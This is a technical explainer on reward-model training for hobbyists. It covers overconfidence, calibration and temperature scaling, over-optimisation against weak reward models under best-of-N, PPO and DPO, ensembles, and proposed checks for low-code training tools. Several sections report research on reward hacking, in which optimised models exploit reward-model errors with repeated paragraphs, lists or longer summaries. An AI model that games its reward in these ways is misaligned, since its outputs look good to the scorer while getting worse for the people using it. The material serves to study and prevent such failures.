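Suppose a reward model already scores the chosen response higher in all 500 of its training pairs. Doubling the weights of its scalar head would double every margin, which would lower the training loss without changing the order of the responses. No finite margin gives the lowest loss, so further training keeps raising the model's confidence without any new evidence.

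The table shows the effect on a model that is right on 75% of held-out pairs. For simplicity, all margins have the same size.

| Size of margin | Confidence | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.56 | 75% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 75% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 75% | 0.23 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.0003 | 2.00 | 75% | 0.25 |

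At a margin of 4, the held-out loss is higher than the 0.69 that random guessing gives, but accuracy has not changed, so someone who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem.

In a large dataset, conflicting labels limit the margins. If annotators prefer step-by-step answers in 75 of 100 similar pairs, and the network cannot tell the pairs apart, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1, which corresponds to 75% confidence. A small dataset may have only one such pair, so no other label limits its margin. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves a version of this for a simple case with three options. Fully minimising the loss on a finite set of comparisons can produce an arbitrarily large loss on new ones, and the chance of this approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Real training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, so the theorem describes a risk that grows with each pass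 through the data.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) observed the early stages in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on two human datasets, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and Community with 137,000. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, as the pairs began to repeat. On held-out pairs, both loss and accuracy were best after one pass. After three, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. This happened even though training adjusted only about 2% of the network's weights.

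The team also left each pair out of some training runs, to compare the probability a model gave it with and without training on it. Training on a pair raised this probability most when people had clearly preferred one response. The models widened their margins on these easy pairs but did not generalise to similar pairs they had not seen. On PRISM, the training loss used people's ratings directly, which could explain part of the effect, but the effect also appeared on Community, where the loss did not use ratings directly.

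The company Cohere had a worse experience. According to *Command A* (2025), its report on a language model of that name, the reward model's performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data. It also used soft labels, which replace the target of 100% with a lower probability. With a target of t, the loss on a pair is

−t × ln P − (1 − t) × ln(1 − P)

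which is lowest when P equals t. A target of 0.95 stops rewarding the network for widening a margin beyond 2.9. Cohere's target for its most reliable labels was 0.999, which allows a margin of 6.9, and its target for ties was 0.5. A hobbyist who finds a flip rate of 10% by rerating some pairs could use 0.9. This sets one ceiling for clear and close pairs alike, but it is easy to apply and needs no extra labels.

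### Better calibration from worse labels

Shen and colleagues found that wrong labels can improve calibration. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and its expected calibration error on RewardBench was 0.183. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, the calibration error fell to 0.086.

The flipped labels lowered the model's confidence without teaching it anything. If a model is overconfident, lowering its confidence brings that confidence closer to its true accuracy. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 93% has a gap of 18 percentage points. If noise lowers its accuracy to 71% and its confidence to 79%, the gap shrinks to 8 points, even though the model makes more mistakes.

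In the extreme case, half the training labels are flipped, and the model gives every response pair a probability of about 50%. When the test includes each pair in both orders, exactly half the labels are 1, so the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is close to zero even though it cannot tell good responses from bad. The failure is visible in the Brier score, which rises to 0.25.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) can also result from two errors that cancel out. Randomly flipped labels push a model towards underconfidence, while memorising the training pairs makes it overconfident. A hobbyist's noisy dataset could produce both errors at once, and they might stop cancelling out after one more training pass.

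### Calibration of recent reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, such as training several small scoring networks and measuring how much they disagree. For models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested on RewardBench, every method had an ECE below 0.1. This is much better than the 0.183 that Shen and colleagues measured, also with UltraFeedback and RewardBench. *RewardUQ* used newer base networks and favored settings with an ECE below 0.05 on a validation set, so a hobbyist who tunes only for accuracy should expect a worse result. The smaller model gave most pairs a probability near 50%, but was slightly overconfident when its probabilities were further from 50%.

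Accurate models tend to be better calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* measured the ECE of Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench 2 and found a strong but imperfect correlation with their accuracy. The correlation was strongest in the Focus and Safety categories and weakest in Maths and Precise instruction following. The paper suggests this is because a response can be partly off-topic or partly unsafe, which suits intermediate levels of confidence, whereas one small mistake makes a maths answer wrong. The test used the probabilities of all four responses to each prompt, so a model that gave each of them 25% would have had a perfect ECE, which is another reason to look at accuracy first.

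A different kind of reward model might avoid the problem of unlimited margins. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model rates each response from 1 to 9, and the software uses the probability of every digit instead of only the most likely one. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other response's distribution.

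| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 69.6% | 0.267 |
| Trained on preference pairs | 81.0% | 0.106 |
| Trained on pairs with quality levels | 90.9% | 0.052 |

These figures are not comparable with the others in this section, because the researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good and checked whether each response was in the right group. The last model had an advantage because its training data included the same three levels. The training set had 130,000 examples, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with a thousand.

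### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence after training. It divides every margin by one number, the temperature T:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin / T))

A temperature of 2 halves every margin. To choose the temperature T, the builder computes the margins on pairs held out of training, tries a range of values of T, and keeps the one that gives the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. This doesn't change the network's weights or the order of the responses.

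For the 100 pairs in the first table, the best temperature is about 1.8. A confidence of 95% comes from a margin of 2.94, and dividing that by 1.8 gives 1.64, or 84% confidence. This is much closer to the 80% of those choices that the model got right. ECE falls from 0.08 to about 0.05, and accuracy stays at 72%. But because the same temperature applies to every pair, correcting the most confident choices also lowers the 65% group, which had been perfectly calibrated, to 59%.

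With so few pairs, even a single number like this temperature is hard to estimate. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.5, so the correction could lower a confidence of 95% to anywhere from 92% to 70%. The builder also needs separate pairs to check the result, because the temperature will fit the pairs used to estimate it better than new ones.

Platt scaling adds a second number:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × margin + b)))

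The builder chooses a and b together in the same way. If b is zero, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. For preference pairs, b should normally be zero, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the margin and should turn a probability of 70% into 30%. That only happens if b is zero. A builder who uses the size of the margin to predict whether the model is right can include b, but the formula may then give a confidence other than 50% to two responses with equal scores.

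In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to a reward model trained on 186,000 responses, with labels that a language model inferred from users' follow-up messages. They fitted the two scaling parameters on half of the normal-difficulty data in RM-Bench and measured an expected calibration error of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. Because the 2.76% was measured after a correction fitted on data from the same benchmark, it does not show how well calibrated the original scores were or how well the correction would work on other text.

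Park and colleagues found that such corrections can fail on unfamiliar text. They studied process reward models, which score unfinished solutions to maths problems and can serve as estimates of the chance of reaching the right answer. For one language model's solutions, the scores had an ECE of 0.11 on a familiar set of problems and 0.51 on harder competition problems. Temperature scaling often failed on the harder set because it changes all predictions by the same rule, whether or not they are too optimistic. Retraining the reward model's last layer to predict how often the language model would succeed worked much better. The team measured that success rate by having the language model finish each solution many times and checking the answers. A program can easily check a maths answer but not whether a poem suits a hobbyist's taste, so the nearest equivalent for the hobbyist is to label examples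 of the new kind of text.

### How many pairs a calibration test needs

ECE is biased upwards on small test sets. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a confidence of about 75% on each of 100 held-out pairs, which the software divides into ten equal groups. The share of right choices in a group of ten has a standard error of 14 points, so it will typically differ from 75% by about 11 points. ECE ignores the direction of these chance differences, so they don't cancel out.

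| Held-out pairs | Pairs per group | Average ECE with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.035 |

*Calibrated Preference Learning* gives 0.1 as an example of a high expected calibration error (ECE) for pairs. A perfectly calibrated model tested this way on 100 pairs would exceed 0.1 more than half the time. Using fewer groups reduces this upward bias, but in a group that covers a wide range of confidence, overconfidence on some pairs can cancel out underconfidence on others.

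The same caution applies to the first table. A perfectly calibrated model with those confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.07, so the measured 0.08 does not by itself show miscalibration. The group with the highest confidence is more informative. At 95% confidence, the model should make one or two mistakes in 30 pairs, but it made six. A calibrated model would make that many only about once in 300 tests. With a small test set, counting the mistakes among the most confident choices can therefore reveal overconfidence that ECE cannot separate from noise.

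### When calibration matters

Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking of the drafts, so a hobbyist who wants the best of 16 drafts can skip calibration and use all the held-out pairs to measure accuracy.

Calibration matters when a decision depends on the probability itself. For example, someone might have the reward model label new pairs and keep those with a confidence of at least 90%, expecting about 5% of them to be wrong. With the model in the first table, 20% would be wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins is safer because it depends only on the order of the margins. When Peng and colleagues did roughly this, accuracy was 87% on the pairs they kept, compared with 77% or 78% on all the pairs. The labels on the discarded half must have been right nearly 70% of the time, so the filter also removed many good labels. A person could label those uncertain pairs instead of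 discarding them.

A threshold can also correct for bad probabilities if the builder has reliable labels for setting it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a related case, in which a language model predicted the outcomes of pushing an object. Training it on comparisons raised the total probability it gave to events that never happen from 0.8% to about 40%. The training preserved its ranking of situations by risk, and a new decision threshold recovered almost all of the lost performance, but choosing that threshold required the true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

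Overconfidence can also lead a program to stop searching too early. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. This gives 7 attempts when p is 50% and 21 when it is 20%. Park and colleagues used the formula to decide how many solutions to generate for each maths problem, up to 64. With the original scores, a small language model almost always got one attempt and solved 23% of the problems. With recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the full budget and solved 46%, close to the 48% it reached with all 64 attempts.

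Combining reward models raises a similar problem. Suppose a hobbyist adds the scores of a personal model and a general one. The personal model, which has memorised its 500 pairs, scores one poem 8 points higher, while the general model scores the other 2 points higher. The first poem wins, even if the personal model is right only 70% of the time at that margin. Dividing each model's scores by its own temperature before adding them would stop the less reliable model from deciding the result merely because its margins are larger.

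## What happens when a model is optimised against a weak reward model

A reward model that is right on 75% of held-out pairs can still be unreliable for choosing among many responses. In best-of-N, a response can get the top score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the more responses there are, the more overrated the winner tends to be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize.

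Suppose the real quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the real quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

| N | Average score of the selected response | Its average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
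| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

At every N, half of the apparent gain is error, but real quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues prove that real quality always rises when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, so if it falls, at least one of those conditions doesn't hold.

The most likely cause is responses unlike any in the training pairs. Suppose one response in 100 repeats its last paragraph several times, and the reward model, which was not trained on this fault, gives it a very high score. Such responses appear in about 2% of random pairs, so they lower pairwise accuracy by at most 2 points. But at least one will be among the candidates for 15% of prompts when N is 16 and for 92% when N is 256, and one will be selected each time. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because rewarding the fault makes it more common.

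### Distance from the starting model

Researchers measure how far optimisation has gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For each response, they take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average this over responses from the optimised model. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N, the usual formula is

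KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256. Once N is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound. If a language model gives the same answer every time, for example, choosing among 256 copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N for the same improvement.

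### The rise and fall of real quality

Gao and colleagues optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against their small reward models, using best-of-N and PPO, and scored the results with the gold reward model. The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b × d)

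PPO: gain = d(a − b × log d)

Here a describes how much early optimisation helps, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the benefit. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.0 when N is about 150 and falls to 0.75 by N = 22,000. If b is 0.5 instead, the gain peaks at only 0.5, when N is about 6. By N = 150 the gain is zero, so the selected response is no better on average than a random one.

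Reward models trained on less data gave lower gold scores and more over-optimisation, although the team found no simple formula linking a and b to the number of pairs. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, optimisation hardly raised the gold score.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, the reward model gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, the top response was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With N = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, so the measured curves only approximate what people would think of the responses.

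Not every reward model produces a rise followed by a fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists three other possibilities: steady improvement, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline. A hobbyist's reward model could cause an immediate decline if it has mainly learned a shortcut that makes responses worse.

### How much gain a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the attainable gain grows roughly as

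√min(log M, K)

More optimisation helps when K is smaller than log M, because the limit is then how far the model may move. When log M is smaller, the data is the limit, and further optimisation mostly exploits errors.

The theory behind this assumes a large collection of possible responses, each with a fixed quality drawn independently from a normal distribution. For each prompt, a random fraction p of them is relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so about 2pM of those are relevant to a new prompt. The labels give no information about the quality of any other response, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of these 2pM. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the gain grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A separate argument limits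 the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a selection rule that come within a constant factor of these limits.

Real reward models don't fit this picture exactly, because they score new responses by features shared with the training pairs. The team therefore tested the formula experimentally. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 responses to each, and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. The team then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

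For testing, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They tried best-of-N with many values of N and recorded the highest average gold score each reward model reached. The table shows how well four formulas fitted these peaks for the smallest reward model at ten training set sizes. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
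| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish between the first two formulas for this reward model, though the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models. Under either formula, the gain grows very slowly with more data. Under the fitted square-root form, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 gives about 41% of the improvement available between 600 and 300,000. Going from 6,000 to 60,000 adds 36%, and the last 240,000 comparisons add 23%. At Branwen's speed, the first step would take 27 hours of labelling and the second would take 270 hours.

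The pattern survived two changes to the experiment. In one, the team drew labels at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The same formula still fitted well, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.96. The noise therefore preserved the shape of the curve, but the fit doesn't show whether the gains stayed as high. In the other, they replaced best-of-N with a calculation that approximates the ideal result of penalised reinforcement learning, and the fit was almost as good. They didn't train a language model against the scores or use human labels.

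The low end of the curve is a poor match for most hobbyist datasets. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, 300 for each of two prompts, and because the batch size was also 600, the reward model's weights changed just once. At 6,000 comparisons there were 20 prompts and ten weight changes. Part of the improvement between these sizes may come from more prompts or longer training instead of more comparisons. A reward model trained in small batches on 600 comparisons from 600 different prompts could start out much better and gain less from the next 5,400.

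### Why the formula does not give a safe N

The theory suggests letting K grow in line with log(pM), and K determines N. But p, the overlap between what one prompt teaches and what another needs, is unknown. For a dataset of 1,000 pairs, setting K equal to log(pM) would give these values:

| Overlap p | K | N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2,700 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 26 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

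The same 1,000 pairs could thus be enough for choosing among thousands of responses, or too few for any selection at all. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure and do not estimate it. It probably also varies within a dataset. Pairs about household tips may help the reward model a lot with a new question about stains but hardly at all with a sonnet, so an N that works for one prompt could be far too large for another.

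Even a hobbyist who knew p could not calculate the best N, because the theory gives the rate of growth rather than exact values. In the experiment, the team found the best N for each reward model from the gold scores, which hobbyists do not have.

You can't tell from held-out accuracy how much optimisation is safe either. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human preferences, starting from five pretrained networks that differed only in their random seeds. Within each size, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet two reward models built on different pretrained networks chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

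### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If one member overrates a response and the others do not, combining their scores can stop it from winning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores

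Suppose the five members score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 against 1. It also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because the variances are 4 and 0, which leaves the first response with 0 and the second with 1.5.

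The team trained the five members on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds, using labels from a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500.

| Result with 44-million-parameter reward models | No flips | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
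| Improvement in final gold score over a single model | up to about 30% | up to about 75% |
| Over-optimisation with the mean | No | Yes |
| Over-optimisation with the lowest score or variance penalty | No | No |

The large percentages partly reflect how badly single models did with noisy labels. With 25% of labels flipped, the ensembles' final choices beat a single model's in about 58% of prompt-by-prompt comparisons. The noise also contributed to over-optimisation, which the team found hard to produce with best-of-N when the labels were clean. A hobbyist with inconsistent labels therefore has more reason than most to use an ensemble.

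With PPO, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance between its members' scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced final quality. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found a smaller benefit from ensembles. In best-of-N on summaries, those chosen by a single reward model with 3 billion parameters beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network, and 90% for five built on separately pretrained networks. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, and it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

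Some faults remained in every ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. In another experiment, summaries became twice as long. The reward models in each ensemble had all learned to overrate the same features, so combining them did not correct these faults.

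Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. If J reward models have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, the mean of their scores is as reliable as that of this many independent models:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent models, and 100 are equivalent to just under 2. Going from one model to five lowers the variance of the error by 40%, but lowers the limit on how much the winner can be overrated by only about 23%, because that limit depends on the standard deviation. The limit still grows with the square root of log N, so an ensemble delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

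Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal an error they all share. If all five overrate a response by 3 points, their scores are as close together as if all five were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can distinguish these cases without outside information or further assumptions. This is a serious limitation for a hobbyist, because all the members will normally learn from one set of labels. If an impatient annotator rejected good long answers, every member will learn to score such answers low, whichever pretrained network it starts from.

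### Gentler selection and fresh labels

Another option is to rely less on the single highest score. Soft best-of-N picks a response at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots, with N fixed at 75. It helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports better results on language models with a pessimistic method, which kept improving as N grew, while ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that provably prevents over-optimisation, but warns that it may be too conservative in practice.

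Of these remedies, only new labels can correct a mistake shared by every member of an ensemble. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting PPO into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each, raises the final gain by b × d × log k if a and b stay the same. The benefit is largest when the reward model is fragile (a high b) and optimisation goes far. They did not test this prediction, and a hobbyist who can add only 100 pairs per round may not be able to keep a and b constant.

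### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but the language model's own probabilities imply a score for each response:

implied score = c × log(new probability / original probability)

Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A lower value of the constant c, which most software calls beta, lets training move the model further from its starting point.

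Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted this curve well. When the limit on this movement was loose, the models were often at their best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately.

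For DPO, the pairwise accuracy of the implied scores had little or no relation to the win rate, so a hobbyist who picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy may end up with one that writes worse text.

DPO fails partly because the preference pairs don't cover most possible responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one pair in which A beats B and another in which B beats A, which is how Branwen recorded ties. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever their probabilities stay equal. The loss is therefore the same whether A and B get 50% each or 1% each, with the other 98% going to the untested answer C. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. With best-of-N, a wrong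 score for C matters only if the language model writes C, whereas DPO can itself make C common.

The data limit from Aouad and colleagues' theory also applies to DPO, because the proof covers any method that learns from the comparisons, but their experiments did not include DPO. Ensembles can also work with DPO, at least in principle. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) tests a pessimistic ensemble method on an artificial problem with 20 possible answers. Three members worked best, and adding more slowed learning.

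Direct evidence from very small datasets is scarce. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) used DPO to teach a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with sets of 65, 97 and 325 pairs. In each pair, the chosen response was Shakespeare's text and the rejected one was the model's attempt. The largest set reused the 65 prompts of the smallest, with five rejected attempts for each. From this task and a second one with far more data, they conclude that DPO adds little to ordinary fine-tuning at this scale. GPT-2 is old and very small, and a stronger model might learn more from the same pairs.

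## Checks that a low-code training tool should run

A hobbyist can detect many of these failures using pairs already in the dataset. A program could do most of the arithmetic, but the tools available in late 2026 mostly leave this work to the user.

### What current tools do

The table compares four tools using their developers' documentation: Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* for the TRL library and *LLM Finetuning with AutoTrain Advanced*, LLaMA Factory's project overview, and Unsloth's March 2026 guide to its Studio.

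| Tool | Trains reward models | Holds out test pairs by default | What it reports | Maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL's RewardTrainer | Yes | No | Loss, accuracy, margin, range of scores | Yes |
| AutoTrain | Yes | No | No tracking unless the user picks a logging tool | No |
| LLaMA Factory | Yes | Not specified | Depends on the monitoring tool | Yes |
| Unsloth Studio | Not listed | No | Loss, learning rate, size of the gradients | Yes |

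None of these documents describes a warning about small datasets, a confidence interval or a calibration report.

TRL's RewardTrainer needs only the name of a base model and a dataset. By default, each accuracy figure it shows during training covers the last ten batches of eight training pairs. The trainer makes three passes through the data, so by the third pass the network has already trained on each of those pairs twice. A reported accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate on new text.

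Other TRL defaults can cause trouble with a small dataset. The trainer drops any pair in which either text is longer than 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), so a set of short stories could lose the longest quarter of its pairs. The trainer also saves intermediate copies of the model every 500 weight updates, but a run on 480 pairs takes only 180 updates. A user who finds that the model started memorising in the second pass therefore has no copy from the end of the first pass.

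Low-code tools often save memory by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. With TRL, the user must then list the scalar head in a separate setting. The head starts with random weights, and Hugging Face warns that it may not train properly if it isn't listed. A tool built on TRL should fill in this setting automatically.

TRL is under active development. It had reached version 1.10 by August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. In June, Hugging Face's *TRL* listed RewardTrainer as a regular feature but marked PPOTrainer, which uses the finished reward model for reinforcement learning, as experimental.

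Hugging Face's AutoTrain was the closest thing to a reward-model trainer for people who don't write code. Hugging Face now says in a notice that it will not fix AutoTrain's bugs, and recommends Axolotl or TRL, another of its own tools. On the same 480 training pairs, AutoTrain's defaults give 60 weight updates at a learning rate of 0.00003, while TRL's give 180 updates at 0.0001. The weights could therefore move roughly ten times as far under TRL's defaults.

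LLaMA Factory has a web interface and supports reward modelling with full training or adapters. Its changelog stops in October 2025, but its list of supported models now includes newer ones such as Qwen3.6.

Unsloth Studio is a free training program that runs in a browser. Its guide describes data formats for instructions and conversations, but none for preference pairs. Unsloth's separate code library supports reward models, according to Unsloth's *Preference Optimization Training*, but the sample DPO script on that page has its line for test data disabled. The developers release updates almost weekly, and Releasebot's *Unsloth Release Notes* (2026) lists an evaluation command from 1 October and a preview of the training text from 19 October, but no reward-model training in Studio up to 4 December.

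The research toolkit AlignTune (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) includes a validator that measures a reward model's accuracy, calibration and correlation with the scores it learned from. Those scores come from rules instead of people. In the toolkit's example, the score is 30% length, 40% sentiment and 30% safety. A high result there means the model reproduces the formula's scores, but the same code could run on human labels.

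### A proposed set of checks

The following checks are a proposal, not a standard, and other thresholds would also be reasonable. The time estimates assume a dataset of 600 pairs, 120 of them held out, and an annotator who judges 200 pairs an hour.

| Check | Input | Extra cost | Sign of failure | Tool's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and split by prompt | The uploaded file | Seconds | A prompt has pairs in both training and test sets | Block |
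| Record who labelled | A code and date for each label | One column | No record, or one person's taste presented as general | Warn; block publication without a record |
| Repeat some labels | 50 to 100 earlier pairs | 15 to 30 minutes | The annotator repeats fewer than 75% of choices | Warn |
| Accuracy with an interval | At least 100 held-out pairs | Seconds | The interval includes 50% | Warn; block reinforcement learning |
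| Length-only and words-only baselines | All the pairs | Seconds | The model has no clear lead over a baseline | Warn |
| Train on a quarter and a half of the data | The training pairs | 75% of a training run | Accuracy does not rise with more pairs | Warn |
| Calibration | At least 200 held-out pairs | Seconds | Too many mistakes among confident choices | Warn and hide the probabilities |
| Compare with an existing reward model | The user's pairs and RewardBench 2 | About one training run | The existing model does as well on the user's pairs | Warn |
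| Read best-of-N winners | 20 new prompts | 320 generated responses and some reading | Winners share a fault or lose to random responses | Warn; block reinforcement learning until the user has looked |

The tool should block an action if the file is broken or if the tool would display a false figure. If the model may be weak, the tool should warn the user but let them continue, because a weak model that stays on its owner's computer does little harm. The tool should be stricter about publication and reinforcement learning, because a published score can mislead people who know nothing about the labels, and reinforcement learning can turn a rare scoring error into a common fault.

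Training tools already commonly block simpler mistakes. Unsloth Studio disables the start button until the user has chosen a model and a dataset, and it shows an error if the user schedules tests without choosing test data. A user should be able to override any block on this list except the one against showing a false figure, and the tool should note the override in the model's documentation.

### Before training

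To find duplicates, the tool can convert every text to lower case, remove extra spaces and compare the results. It should delete exact repeats and any pair with two identical responses. If the same pair appears with opposite labels, the annotator may have been recording a tie, so the tool should put both copies in the training set or both in the test set. It should then group pairs whose prompts are the same or nearly the same and assign each whole group to one of the two sets. It should also report how many pairs fall within the length limit.

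If a file has no separate prompt column, as with those made for AutoTrain's reward trainer, the tool can treat the shared opening of each pair's two texts as the prompt. When both responses start with the same words, such as "Sure, here is a poem", the recovered prompt is too long and may not match the one recovered from another pair with the same prompt. Grouping two prompts whenever one begins with the other fixes most of these cases. It sometimes groups unrelated prompts, but this only makes the groups larger than necessary.

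The tool should record a code for each annotator, which can be a pseudonym, the date, and the model that wrote the responses. If friends helped, the tool can calculate the effective number of annotators from each person's share of the labels. When a user uploads a model, TRL can already draft a model card, the description that accompanies a published model. A low-code tool could add a line to that card such as "One person supplied 540 of the 600 labels."

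To collect the repeated labels, the tool should wait at least a day, pick pairs at random, hide the earlier choices and swap the left and right responses in half of the pairs. If the annotator repeats 51 of 60 choices, the estimated flip rate is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14%. The 75% threshold corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%.

The tool should choose which pairs to recheck at random, because rechecking only the model's mistakes can inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 120 held-out pairs, and the tool asks the annotator to reconsider only the 35 mistakes. If the annotator changes ten of those labels, measured accuracy rises from 71% to 79% with no change in the model. Some of the 85 labels that agreed with the model may also be wrong, but the annotator is never asked to recheck them.

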